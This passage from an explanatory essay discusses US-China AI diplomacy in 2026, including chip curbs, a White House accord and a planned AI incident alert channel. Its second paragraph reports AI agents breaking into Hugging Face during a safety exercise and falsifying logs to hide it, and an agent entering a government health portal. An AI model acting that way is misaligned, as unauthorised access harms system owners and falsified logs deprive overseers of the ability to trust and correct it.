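It does help to explain why the United States and China have agreed on so little since. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because America leads in AI but China is near enough to believe it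 can catch up, so neither wants to be held back. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incidents of 2026 brought governments back to a subject that the last two summits had nearly abandoned. That summer, almost 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. The companies that signed the White House accord promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The break-ins probably prompted that clause, since it closely matches what the agents did, but the accord's published passages do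 not mention them.

Once there were actual break-ins to discuss, nobody needed to quote the Declaration's 2023 phrase about "unintended issues of control." The 2026 wording describes what the agents did, in plainer language than the Declaration's. The Declaration may have prepared individual officials to take such events seriously, but the official texts of 2026 show no sign of this.

The two governments may have to be more exact than any of the summits were in order to use their planned alert channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said that before either government could use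 the channel, each would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.
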